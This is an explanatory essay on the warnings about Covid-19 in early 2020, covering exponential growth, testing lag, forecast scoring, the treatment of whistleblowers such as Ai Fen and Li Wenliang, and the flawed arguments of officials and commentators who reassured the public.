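# Early Covid-19 warnings, why they were dismissed, and what that implies for warnings about AI

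## Background: the first weeks of 2020 and how to judge a warning

Covid-19 is a respiratory disease caused by SARS-CoV-2, a coronavirus that was new to science when doctors in the Chinese city of Wuhan began to see patients with it in December 2019. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, called the outbreak a pandemic ten weeks after the first public report, and by the end of March 2020 the virus had reached nearly every country. During those ten weeks, some people warned that something very bad was coming, while many others, including officials and experts, said there was little to fear.

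People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the first weeks of 2020, because both cases involve fast growth that most people do not yet feel. A resident of Milan in early February could look around and see nothing wrong. People disagree about how far the similarity goes beyond that.

### From Wuhan to a pandemic

The dates below come mainly from the timeline WHO published in April 2020 and from *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, a history by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the global response. Most of the Italian dates come from *Epidemiological characteristics of COVID-19 cases and estimates of the reproductive numbers* (Riccardo, Ajelli and colleagues, 2020).

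| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission reports a cluster of pneumonia cases |
| 12 January 2020 | China publicly shares the genetic sequence of the virus |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese national television confirms that the virus passes from person to person |
| 23 January | Wuhan locks down, with 581 reported cases and 17 deaths |
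| 30 January | WHO declares an international health emergency, with 7,818 confirmed cases, 82 of them outside China |
| 20 February | Doctors in Lombardy diagnose Italy's first locally acquired case |
| 23 February | Italy closes off 11 northern towns |
| 4 March | Italy shuts all its schools and suspends large gatherings |
| 9 March | Italy announces a national lockdown |
| 11 March | WHO calls Covid-19 a pandemic, with more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

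The international health emergency was WHO's highest formal alert. The independent experts who advise on such declarations met on 22 and 23 January, could not agree, and asked to meet again within ten days. The Independent Panel judged that most countries did not respond adequately even after the emergency was declared. Nearly six weeks after the declaration, WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, citing "alarming levels of inaction" as well as the spread of the disease.

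Italy imposed restrictions in steps, and each step soon became inadequate. On 9 March, Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte locked down 60 million people, saying that measures introduced two days earlier were no longer sufficient, according to a Reuters report that the World Economic Forum (2020) published.

### How fast an epidemic grows

The reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects. An outbreak grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Riccardo and colleagues estimated it at about 3 in Lombardy before any controls. The doubling time is how long the number of infections takes to double.

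Suppose that 100 people in a country have caught the virus and that the total doubles every four days. After *t* days, the total is 100 × 2^(*t*/4). The last column shows the total someone would expect if they watched the first two weeks and assumed that each later two-week period would add the same number of infections.

| Time | Doublings | Infections | Straight-line guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100 | 100 |
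| 2 weeks | 3.5 | about 1,130 | about 1,130 |
| 4 weeks | 7 | 12,800 | about 2,160 |
| 6 weeks | 10.5 | about 144,800 | about 3,190 |

By week six the straight-line guess is too low by a factor of 45. Psychologists call this kind of error exponential growth bias.

A doubling time of four days is realistic. In the speech of 11 March, the Director-General of WHO (2020) said that cases outside China had risen 13-fold in two weeks, or one doubling every 3.8 days. Some of that rise must reflect wider testing, but a steady rate of undercounting does not change the doubling time. If a country finds one infection in twenty throughout, its count is far too low but still doubles as fast as infections do. For this reason Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, argued that governments needed no sophisticated model to see that action was urgent. The reproduction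 number helps governments judge how much transmission they must prevent (half of it if the number is 2, three-quarters if it is 4), but not how soon they must act.

In January, though, the doubling time was uncertain. *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* lists estimates from 2.9 to 7.4 days, based on data up to 22 or 23 January. In the example above, the slower rate would produce about 5,100 infections after six weeks and the faster rate about 2.3 million. A careful reader of the science in late January could have held either view. Sanche, Lin and colleagues (2020) later concluded in *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2* that the fast end was right for Wuhan, with a doubling time of 2.3 to 3.3 days, where initial estimates had suggested six or seven.

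### Why confirmed cases trail infections

Nobody in early 2020 could count infections. Governments counted confirmed cases, meaning people who had tested positive, and these lagged behind infections. Where only hospital patients were tested, the lag included the incubation period before symptoms, the time until the person was ill enough for hospital, and the wait for a test result. Pellis and colleagues found that the incubation period and the time from symptoms to hospital together averaged at least nine days everywhere they looked except Singapore. European cases were doubling about every three days, so a nine-day delay hid three doublings, or an eightfold rise in infections.

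The slower epidemic in the table has 12,800 infections at week four. With the same nine-day delay, a testing system that caught every infection would show about 2,700. If tests reached only one infected person in ten, the official figure would be about 270.

Real testing was often worse than that. Until 27 February the United States tested only recent travellers from China and close contacts of confirmed cases, so an infection that someone picked up from an unknown source at home would have gone unnoticed. *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States* (Perkins, Cavany and colleagues, 2020) gives a median estimate of 108,689 infections by 12 March, when 1,514 locally acquired cases had been reported. The range runs from about 1,000 to 14 million, so the median deserves little weight, but the paper's claim that infections probably outnumbered cases at least tenfold is better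 supported. *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* (Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2021) used a different model and estimated that by 8 March surveillance had caught about 9 in every 1,000 American infections and 35 in every 1,000 European ones. Patient records also show the gap in Italy, where Riccardo and colleagues counted 819 people whose symptoms had begun before 20 February, the day the country found its first local case.

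All of these are reconstructions, and a minister in February did not have them. But the gap could be estimated at the time from cases detected abroad. On 17 January, when Wuhan had confirmed 41 cases, Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City*, estimated the total from three infected travellers whom Thailand and Japan had detected. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from an airport serving 19 million, so a resident had roughly a 1 in 5,800 chance of leaving the country on any given day. If detection came ten days after infection, the chance that a given case would be detected abroad was about 1 in 580. Three such cases therefore implied some 1,700 in Wuhan. The estimate ranged from 427 to 4,471, and even the lower end was ten times the official count.

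### Forecasts, warnings and base rates

A forecast is a stated probability or number for a defined outcome by a defined date, such as a 20% chance of more than 100,000 confirmed cases by 1 April. Anyone can check it afterwards. A warning is a claim that a serious harm is likely enough to justify acting now, so it can be sound even if the harm never comes. Someone who put the chance of a global epidemic at 10% in late January could sensibly have told a hospital to order masks, while expecting that they would probably not be needed.

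The fair way to judge a forecast is by what the forecaster could have known at the time, because the outcome alone doesn't show whether the judgement was sound. Someone who predicted catastrophe because of a dream was right about 2020 but had judged badly, while someone who gave a pandemic a 15% chance on good evidence may have judged well, even though one happened.

The base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened before, was one of the things anyone could have known. WHO's emergency declaration on 30 January was its sixth since 2005. The earlier five were for influenza in 2009, polio and Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016 and Ebola again in 2019. Only the influenza became a pandemic, and it proved much milder than officials had feared. By that count, the base rate was one pandemic in five declarations, with no disaster on the scale of Covid-19. Five is a very small sample,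 and a historian who started from the pandemics of the past century would have reached a different number. Either way, the base rate is a starting estimate that evidence about the case at hand should change. By 30 January that evidence included person-to-person spread outside China.

### Scoring a probability

The standard way to grade a probability forecast comes from meteorology. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score meant to give weather forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed. For yes-or-no questions, the version now usually used is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 2% scores 0.96, a forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and a forecast of 80% scores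 0.04.

Squaring the error rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that the chance of rain is 30%. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she rounds down to "no rain", it is 0.30, and if she announces certain rain, it is 0.70. Any number other than the one she believes would give her a higher, and therefore worse, expected score. Statisticians call a formula with this property a proper scoring rule. The log score is another, and *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) used it to grade disease modellers. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so anyone who called an event impossible and then saw it occur receives a score of minus infinity.

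Brier's paper also shows how to use base rates in grading forecasts. In one set of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who could not tell rainy days from dry ones would have done best to say 30% every time, which scores 0.42 on Brier's original scale (twice the modern one). The real forecaster scored 0.19. Skill means beating the base rate, and it takes a run of forecasts to show it, so one score for one pandemic is weak evidence of skill.

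### Hindsight

Most people who made claims in early 2020 gave no probabilities to score. Readers have to judge those claims from memory or old articles, already knowing what happened. The review article *Hindsight Bias* describes how people who know the outcome of an event believe it was more predictable than it seemed beforehand. They may misremember what they thought, overrate how likely the event was all along, or overrate their own ability to predict it.

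*Hindsight bias causally decreases trust in government* reports an experiment with 778 participants in the United States in March and April 2020. In April, at the peak of the first wave, participants remembered supporting stricter measures in March than they actually had. The experiment also indicates that this bias lowered their trust in their government, presumably because people judge leaders more harshly when they wrongly believe they knew better themselves.

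About a year later, the Independent Panel cautioned against calling the right action at each stage "obvious", given how uncertain the course of a new disease is. The caution is fair, but asking why so few governments acted on Imai and colleagues' estimate doesn't require hindsight, because the estimate was published on 17 January.

### The four outcomes

Cases can be sorted by whether a warning was given and whether the harm occurred. Weather services sort their records this way, as the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) explains in its guide to checking forecasts, the website of the *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*.

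| | Serious harm followed | No serious harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Warned** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Did not warn** | Miss | Correct negative |

The guide gives an invented year of daily rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct negatives. The forecaster caught 78% of the rainy days. Someone who predicted rain every day would have caught all of them, but would have been wrong on 260 days out of 365. The share of disasters that a person foresaw is therefore not informative unless we also know how often they raised false alarms.

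For Covid-19, that second figure is usually missing. Imagine 100 commentators who predict catastrophe at every new outbreak, and ten who assess each outbreak and raise the alarm only over Covid-19. By the summer of 2020, all 110 can point to a correct warning. Someone who collects these warnings will find ten from the first group for every one from the second, and can't tell the groups apart without a record of false alarms from earlier years, which nobody has compiled.

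In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that an accurate prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. They examined economists' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*. Denrell (2013) summarises the result in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reporting that the economists who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall, while those who became known for one or two bold successes were wrong more often than not.

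This does not show that the people who warned early about Covid-19 were just lucky. The consensus on interest rates comes from forecasters with decades of practice, which nobody has with a new virus. False alarms are also not always a fault. The WMO guide points out that a forecaster may be right to warn too often on purpose when missing an event would be very harmful, as with fog at an airport. The table also misclassifies some successful warnings, which matters more for epidemics than for rain. If a warning leads people to act and their action prevents serious harm, the warning is counted as a false alarm.

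## People who warned early and what happened to them

The people remembered for warning early in 2020 all turned out to be right. Police in Wuhan made one of them sign a letter admitting that he had broken the law. An American official lost his post, and an academic's colleagues laughed at him over lunch. Some of these responses hurt only the person who gave the warning, while others also kept information from people who needed it.

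### Two doctors in Wuhan

Ai Fen ran the emergency department of Wuhan Central Hospital, a few kilometres from the Huanan seafood market, where some of the first patients worked. She told her story to the Chinese magazine *People* in March 2020. Censors soon deleted the interview, but readers kept copies, and Science Integrity Digest published a translation in *Dr. Ai Fen, the Wuhan Whistle* (2020).

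In the second half of December, two patients came to Ai's department with infections that did not respond to treatment. On the afternoon of 30 December, a colleague showed her a laboratory report with the words "SARS coronavirus". SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) had killed almost 800 people after it emerged in China in 2002. Ai phoned two hospital offices and warned the head of respiratory medicine and the doctors in her own department. She also circled the words in red and sent a photograph of the report to a former classmate. By that night the photograph had reached doctors all over Wuhan, and the hospital was passing on an order from the city's health authorities not to release information about the pneumonia, in case it caused panic.

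On the morning of 2 January, a hospital disciplinary official gave her what she called an unprecedented reprimand for spreading rumours. She was told to instruct each of the 200 or so people in her department, in person or by phone, to say nothing about the disease, even to their husbands. She had already told her staff to wear masks, and when managers refused to allow isolation gowns because they would cause panic, she had staff wear them under their white coats. One of her nurses fell ill on 11 January, and managers told staff to remove the words "viral pneumonia" from the report. Five days later, a deputy head of the hospital was still telling senior doctors not to scare people.

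By 9 March, four of the hospital's staff had died and more than 200 had caught the virus. Ai believes an open warning would have saved some of them. She points out that the worst cases were in departments such as ophthalmology and breast surgery, where nobody had told the doctors to protect themselves. ChinaTalk's *Central Wuhan Hospital ER Head Whistleblower*, a second, partly summarised translation, reports that 40 staff in her own department were infected, about one in five, compared with roughly one in twenty across the whole hospital. But her staff also saw far more of the disease (655 patients with fever on 21 January alone), so the comparison can't show whether the masks worked.

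Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital whom Ai did not know, was one of the people who passed on her photograph. On 30 December he posted it to a group chat to warn former classmates and colleagues. The police summoned him on 3 January, and he signed a letter acknowledging that his actions were "illegal". He went back to work, caught the virus and died on 7 February. Public anger led the National Supervisory Commission, China's anti-corruption agency, to investigate. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) recounts that the commission called the letter improper and urged the police to revoke it, while the state news agency accused "hostile forces" of turning a loyal Party member into an opposition hero. The Wuhan police apologised the same day, 19 March, according to Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020). A deputy police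 chief received one demerit, and the officer who had reprimanded Li received an admonition.

The commission also partly defended the police. According to China Daily, it found that they had acted lawfully in looking into the matter and that some of what Li passed on did not match the findings at the time. The second finding is correct. Taiwan News quotes Li's message as reporting seven cases of SARS, but the virus turned out to be a new relative of the one that causes SARS. The warning was still sound, because a doctor who took precautions against SARS in the first days of January would have been much safer from the new virus too.

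Ai kept her job and, unlike Li, never had to face the police. But after her interview, an Australian television programme reported that she was missing. Reporters Without Borders' *Whistleblowing doctor missing after criticizing Beijing's coronavirus censorship* (2020) repeated the report. In April the organisation added that a new video, if genuine, suggested she was free to move.

### Testing without permission in Seattle

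Helen Chu, an infectious disease expert, worked on the Seattle Flu Study, which collected nasal swabs from across the region to track influenza. On 21 January, health officials identified the first known American case of Covid-19, in a traveller who had returned to the Seattle area from Wuhan. Official tests were then limited to travellers and their contacts, so they could not show whether the virus was already spreading locally. Chu had a stock of swabs from people with no link to China, and testing those could show it.

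The Independent reported that every authority she asked refused permission. According to Business Insider, officials refused because the participants had not agreed to coronavirus tests and the study lacked certification for clinical testing. Consent and certification requirements protect patients, and in an ordinary winter few people would have objected to them.

Chu held off for a couple of weeks, but in late February, as the virus spread outside China, she began testing anyway. The team soon found an infected person in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, and told the public health authorities. The researchers then compared the virus's genetic code in different samples and concluded that it had been spreading undetected in the United States for six weeks. GeekWire reports that in March state regulators told the team to stop testing altogether, citing the rules of Medicare, the federal health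 insurance programme. At that point officials had confirmed 190 infections in the Seattle area, but the team estimated that there were 1,100 and that the number was doubling every six days.

Within days the study's principal investigator said he had found a way forward with the state. FDAnews' *Regulatory Issues Freeze Bill Gates-Backed COVID-19 Study* reports that the Food and Drug Administration later paused a related Seattle project because its home sampling kit lacked a separate federal authorisation, although the state had approved the test and nobody had questioned its accuracy. Chu seems to have suffered no penalty, and the regulators' orders were all directed at the testing.

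### Three officials in the US government

Rick Bright was director of the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the federal agency that pays to develop vaccines and drugs against epidemics. In late January he heard that a worldwide shortage of N95 masks, which filter out fine particles, could endanger medical staff, and he tried to get the government to buy more. WGBH's *Whistleblower* (2020) describes two meetings on 23 January, the day that Wuhan locked down. In one, by Bright's account, his superior Robert Kadlec gave the warning little attention. In the other, Kadlec and the health secretary, Alex Azar, were surprised by his urgency and replied that the country could keep the virus out.

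On 20 April, Kadlec moved Bright to a lesser post at the National Institutes of Health, and on 5 May Bright filed a whistleblower complaint. A letter by the Republican congressman Jordan (2020) gives the same dates. According to KPBS, Bright told reporters that one reason for the move was his reluctance to promote hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump favoured as a treatment. In his complaint, as The Intercept (2020) summarised it, he also said that he had resisted steering contracts to companies with political connections. The complaint included his warning about masks, which people often give as the reason he lost his job, but he had given that warning three months before the transfer.

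The health department settled Bright's whistleblower complaint in August 2021. Al Arabiya's *US settles scientist's whistleblower complaint about COVID-19 response* (2021) quotes Bright's lawyer as saying he would receive back pay and damages. Neither side published the terms, and the settlement doesn't establish that his account of January was right.

Kadlec also appears in the emails of Carter Mecher, a physician who advised the Department of Veterans Affairs and had helped write the national strategy for pandemic influenza under President George W. Bush. *Any Way You Cut It, This Is Going to Be Bad* (Kime, 2020) reports that on 28 January Mecher told an informal group of officials and academics that WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were "behind the curve". He reminded the group that they had made fun of him for wanting to close schools, and said he now wanted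 to close universities too.

The group called itself Red Dawn, after a 1984 film in which Americans resist an invasion. According to ABC News' *As coronavirus threatened invasion, a new 'Red Dawn' team*, 25 federal officials received its emails at some point. One was Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, who later said he "didn't pay that much attention". Others learned things from the emails that they should have heard from their own departments. When one member described a young woman who had left Wuhan without symptoms and infected five relatives, Kadlec asked whether this was true, because it would mean there was a huge hole in the country's screening.

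The group's best evidence came from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship that Japan quarantined at Yokohama on 3 February. In a little more than two weeks, 691 people on board caught the virus, including passengers who had stayed in their cabins, and many of them had no symptoms. Mecher applied the ship's rates of infection and illness to the United States, and on 25 February he circulated a chart projecting up to 1.7 million American deaths. American Oversight's *We Are Flying Blind* (2020) sets the chart beside the president's assurance the next day that the number of cases would soon be close to zero. On 28 February, Mecher estimated that 30,736 veterans would die within three months. Hospital executives fell silent that month when another member, James Lawler, told them to expect 96 million infections and as many as 480,000 deaths unless the government responded aggressively.

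The United States had counted more than 140,000 deaths by July, after lockdowns in much of the country. That count neither confirms nor refutes Lawler's figure, which was for a weak response. Mecher was clearly too pessimistic at least once, when he wrote on 2 March that it was too late for closures and distancing to help Seattle. They did slow the outbreak there, and New York became the worst-hit city. Mecher kept his job throughout. The emails reached senior people, but the group had no formal standing that would have obliged those people to reply.

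Nancy Messonnier directed CDC's centre for respiratory diseases and was the agency's main spokesperson on the virus. On 25 February she told reporters on a conference call that the virus would spread in American communities and that disruption to daily life might be severe. The open questions, she said, were when it would spread and how many people would fall severely ill. She had told her children over breakfast that the family should prepare. The transcript from CDC (2020) shows that she based her warning on local spread in seven places, including Italy, Iran and South Korea, and acknowledged that spread in the United States might be "reasonably mild" or very severe.

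She also said that there was no community spread in the country yet. The next day the CDC identified the first infection without a link to travel, and she later accepted that other cases had gone undetected. Although her warning alarmed the president, she was still underestimating the problem.

Share prices fell sharply and Trump was angry. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, then under Democratic control, reconstructed what followed. Within hours Azar held a second briefing and said the disease was contained. On 26 February the White House required the vice-president's office to approve all media requests about the virus. Messonnier had short calls from the director of CDC and from Azar, and she remembers being upset after Azar's. What he said is unknown because government lawyers claimed executive privilege over it.

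Press reports said that Trump had threatened to fire Messonnier. But in the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Interview of Nancy Messonnier* (2021), she said that nobody had told her to tone down her language and that she knew of no action against her job. Her role as spokesperson shrank in March because the White House took over public communication. CDC's *Transcript* (2020) shows her leading a briefing two weeks after her warning, although some accounts imply that she disappeared from public view the day after it. CDC then held no briefings between 9 March and 29 May, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Timeline of Political Interference* (2021). She left CDC in the spring of 2021, under the next administration, soon after the agency had moved her off its Covid-19 task force.

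### Ridicule, and the fear of it

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did not warn anyone in time, and he published an apology on 30 March. *On "armchair epidemiology"* describes a message he received on 4 February from a friend asking how worried she should be about the coronavirus. He took two minutes to reply that the ordinary flu was a much greater risk, though the new virus was worth watching. At the end of March she wrote again to say that both her parents had Covid-19 and her father had gone to the emergency room.

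Aaronson's apology partly judges him with hindsight. Five days before that first reply, WHO had counted 82 cases outside China, and he calls his answer strictly correct. His self-criticism is stronger for the weeks that followed. By mid-to-late February he accepted that millions might die, and said so on Facebook, but it took him a few more weeks to feel that he should drop everything else. He blamed the delay mostly on emotion and described himself as "too fearful of embarrassment" to serve as an early warning system.

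Some of his readers had similar stories. One had said at a faculty lunch in mid-February that the American Physical Society should cancel its big March meeting. Several people laughed, and the head of department accused him of "fear-mongering" in front of everyone. The society cancelled the meeting less than two days before it was due to open. Also in February, the technology news site Recode ran an article about nervous investors in Silicon Valley, where one investment firm was asking visitors not to shake hands. Some of the investors took the article as mockery.

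Another reader said that on 9 March he asked his friends how many Americans would die of the virus in 2020. His own estimate was about 3 million, assuming that everyone would catch it and 1% would die. That sounded crazy to him, so he posted 30,000 out of embarrassment and wrote at the time that he was "chickening out". Official counts for the year came to roughly 350,000, so both of his figures were wrong by about a factor of ten. He would have done better to question his assumptions than to divide his estimate by a hundred.

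Nobody punished any of these people, and their embarrassment was slight compared with what happened to people who gave warnings in Wuhan. But when fear of embarrassment keeps someone from giving a warning, there is no reprimand or deleted interview for historians to find. We know about these cases only because a few people admitted to them on a blog.

### Organisers and cities that acted early

Mobile World Congress, the largest trade fair of the mobile phone industry, normally brings about 100,000 people to Barcelona. Its organisers cancelled it on 12 February, twelve days before it was due to open, although Spanish officials insisted there was no health reason to do so. They did so only after many of their biggest exhibitors had withdrawn, so it was the exhibitors who acted early. The exhibitors and the city's hotels and restaurants bore much of the cost. Spain entered a national lockdown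 about a month after the cancellation.

In California, Santa Clara County declared a local health emergency in early February, when it knew of two cases. San Francisco declared an emergency on 25 February, the day of Messonnier's briefing, before it had confirmed a case in any resident. These declarations let officials move staff and money quickly without closing anything. The more disruptive step came on 16 March, when the counties around San Francisco Bay issued the country's first stay-at-home orders. By then the early declarations had given them several weeks to prepare.

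### Which costs delayed information

| Cost | Who bore it | Effect on what others knew |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Ai Fen, Li Wenliang | Staff at a Wuhan hospital stopped sharing what they knew from 2 to 20 January |
| Loss of position or role | Messonnier | CDC held no public briefings for over eleven weeks |
| Loss of position or role | Bright | Little, since officials had dismissed his mask warning three months earlier |
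| Ridicule | Mecher, the academic at the lunch | None from Mecher, who kept writing; others kept quiet or softened their numbers |
| Money | Exhibitors and organisers in Barcelona | None, and the cancellation itself drew attention to the danger |
| No personal cost | Chu | About two weeks' delay before anyone tested the Seattle swabs |

Of all these, the reprimands in Wuhan did the most harm per day. Infections doubled between five and eight times in those 18 days, based on the doubling time that Sanche and colleagues later estimated for the city. The silencing of one hospital can't be blamed for all of that growth, because Wuhan's health commission had announced the cluster of pneumonia on 31 December and Ai's photograph was already circulating. But her colleagues were not allowed to tell one another that patients were infecting people, which Ai had inferred because patients kept coming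 after the market closed on 1 January.

At the study's own doubling time, a two-week delay in Seattle meant about five times as many infections. The delay arose because officials applied rules written for ordinary medical research, which had no quick way to make an exception. It did not require anyone to act in bad faith or to be punished for warning.

The silence at CDC lasted longest but began late. By 9 March Italy was in lockdown and anyone who read a newspaper knew that the virus was dangerous, so what Americans lost was mainly practical advice. Anne Schuchat, then the agency's second-in-command, told the committee she believed that letting CDC speak accurately would have reduced deaths in those months. She was there at the time, but she had an interest in defending her agency, and nobody has tested her judgement against data.

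### Early warners who paid nothing, and alarms that were wrong

Many people warned early and apparently came to no harm. Helen Branswell, a reporter at the health news site Stat, wrote on Twitter on 2 January that she did not like the look of the outbreak. The Los Angeles Times' *Many U.S. health experts underestimated the coronavirus* names three more. Daniel Lucey of Georgetown University wrote on 7 January that the pneumonia was "Disease X", WHO's label for an unknown germ that could cause a devastating epidemic. Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins University began blogging about the outbreak on 20 January and thought it could not be contained. His colleague Caitlin Rivers tweeted her worries from the beginning. All four worked outside government and commented on outbreaks as part of their jobs.

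A collection of case histories leaves such people out, because nothing happened to them. It also leaves out anyone who was punished or mocked for warning about an outbreak that then faded. So we can't use it to learn how often early warners suffer, or whether people who suffer for a warning are more likely to be right. On the day of the apology, David Karger, another of Aaronson's readers, asked him how many supposedly unreliable people had been wrong about the virus. Aaronson agreed that they deserved no extra credit, but he had no count.

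Earlier outbreaks are more useful than early 2020 for finding alarmists who were wrong, because in 2020 the disaster came. In 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new swine influenza, and David Sencer, the director of the CDC, urged the government to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated. The pandemic never came, doctors linked the vaccine to rare cases of paralysis, and the government halted the campaign in December. Early the next year the incoming health secretary removed Sencer from his post.

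## What the reassurers said and how good their reasons were

Many of the people who told the public not to worry in early 2020 remembered earlier alarms that had come to nothing, as Sencer's had. They had other reasons too, several of which were sensible in January but indefensible by the end of February.

### Few cases so far

On 26 January, a newspaper quoted Canada's health minister, Patty Hajdu, as saying that the risk to Canadians was extremely low and they had no need to be alarmed. A month later, President Trump called the low rate of infection in the United States "almost a miracle", as Columbia Journalism Review reported.

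Hajdu was right about that week, when hardly anyone outside China had the virus. But Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, explained at the time in *“No Reason for Alarm” Is a Foolishly Over-Reassuring Message* (2020) that this was no reason for calm, because worry is about the future. Parents vaccinate children against measles when there is little measles around, and people start saving for retirement decades before they retire. Sandman wanted officials to tell people that things would probably get worse and might get much worse.

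A low count was also weak evidence as long as officials tested only travellers from China and their contacts. William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University, trusted the same kind of screening. In the New York Times article *Wuhan coronavirus looks increasingly like a pandemic, experts say* (McNeil, 2020), he said the virus was unlikely to spread widely in countries with alert health systems, because doctors would ask every feverish patient about travel to China or contact with someone who had been there.

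The best-known reassurance of the period came from the American news site Vox. On 31 January it tweeted a set of short questions and answers, one of which was "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic?" Vox answered "No," according to TheWrap's *Vox Deletes January Tweet About Coronavirus That Really Has Not Aged Well*. The article behind the tweet was more careful. The Bulwark's *The Media Is Not the Problem with COVID-19* checked notorious headlines against the stories beneath them and found that Vox's reporter had written of "too many unknowns" and told readers to brace for an escalation. Three days after the tweet, Vox posted another saying that the virus was on track to become a pandemic.

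Vox deleted the first tweet on 24 March, when more than 600 Americans had died, because it "no longer reflects the current reality of the coronavirus story". The Washington Examiner objected that the tweet had never described current reality. It was a prediction, and on 31 January nobody had grounds to answer with an unqualified no.

### Flu kills more

On 24 January, the nonprofit news service KFF Health News published *Something Far Deadlier Than The Wuhan Virus Lurks Near You*, which other outlets copied for weeks. In it, Schaffner said that the coronavirus would be "a blip on the horizon" compared with influenza and that the risk was trivial. The article correctly reported that the new virus had killed 26 people, all of them in China, while flu had killed 6,600 Americans since the autumn and could kill 61,000 in a bad year.

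The Bulwark traced much of the later flu coverage to this one article, which USA Today reprinted. Axios' *Why we panic about coronavirus, but not the flu* (2020), published on 29 January, told readers that if they were "freaking out" about the coronavirus but had not had a flu shot, they had it backwards. *Let's stick to the facts on the coronavirus* (Foss, 2020) reminded readers in Tennessee of the medical proverb that hoofbeats usually mean horses, not zebras. On 2 March, when Italy had already sealed off 11 towns, the vaccine developer Paul Offit said he couldn't imagine the virus doing even a tenth of the damage that flu does each year.

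All of them compared a disease at its usual level with one that was doubling every few days. Readers could have spotted the problem on 24 January, because the original article also reported that each patient seemed to infect about two others, that nobody had antibodies and that there was no treatment.

On 9 March, Trump tweeted that flu had killed 37,000 Americans the year before and Covid-19 only 22 so far, and argued that life and the economy should carry on. Gizmodo's *Stop Comparing the New Coronavirus to the Flu* called such comparisons dangerously short-sighted. Even a rough calculation would have shown that Covid-19 deaths could pass the flu figure within weeks. Going from 22 to 37,000 takes 10.7 doublings. At one doubling every 3.8 days, the rate implied by WHO's figures that week, American deaths would reach 37,000 after 41 days, on 19 April. The official count passed that number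 on about 18 April. The match is partly luck, since deaths doubled faster than this in March and more slowly in April, when most Americans were staying at home.

The two totals also measured different things, as Scientific American's *Comparing COVID-19 Deaths to Flu Deaths Is like Comparing Apples to Oranges* explains. The annual flu figures are estimates that include deaths never diagnosed as flu, whereas the early Covid-19 figures counted only deaths of people diagnosed with the disease, so the comparison made Covid-19 look smaller than it was.

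A few people took the comparison back. *Are you more likely to die from the flu than coronavirus?* (Funke, 2020) examined the claims of Drew Pinsky, a television doctor who had scolded the press on 3 February for neglecting flu. Pinsky apologised in April and said that equating the two diseases had been wrong. At the end of the year, the news service that had published Schaffner's "blip" remark repeated it in an article for the Los Angeles Times as an example of how experts had underestimated the virus.

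### No proof of spread, and no proof that masks work

On 14 January, WHO tweeted that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence" that the virus passed between people. WHO accurately relayed what the authorities had reported, and one of its scientists told journalists the same day that limited spread was possible. But Ai Fen's hospital was forbidding its doctors to discuss such evidence. Outsiders had not heard of Ai, though they knew that Chinese officials had concealed the extent of SARS in 2003, so they had reason to give the lack of reports little weight.

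Experts were also slow to accept that people could spread the virus before they felt ill. In early February the evidence consisted of anecdotes from China and one German study. Anthony Fauci told McNeil that people without symptoms "are not normally major drivers of epidemics". That was a fair summary of earlier epidemics, and German officials soon learned that the traveller at the centre of the study had felt ill after all. But European disease modellers had just estimated that 75% of infected travellers from China would land before they had symptoms and walk past the thermal cameras. If there was even a fair chance that they were infectious, governments could not count on keeping the virus out.

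Experts sometimes corrected an alarming number but ignored what the corrected number implied. In January Eric Feigl-Ding, then at Harvard, tweeted in horror that the reproduction number was 3.8. Madrigal (2020) reported in *China Coronavirus* that the researchers behind the estimate had already lowered it to 2.5, and that one epidemiologist called the tweets "fearmongering hyperbole". Feigl-Ding had made a mistake, but at 2.5 a government must still prevent 60% of transmission to stop an outbreak from growing, and no country outside China was trying to do anything like that.

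The reassurers kept demanding proof about masks longer than about anything else. In late February the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, tweeted "STOP BUYING MASKS", and on 2 March he told television viewers that masks had "not been proven to be effective" for the general public. Columbia Journalism Review's *Unmasking certainty* describes how news organisations repeated such claims. Forbes said in a headline that masks might increase the risk of infection, and the story drew more than 4.5 million views. In early April, the CDC told everyone to cover their faces in public.

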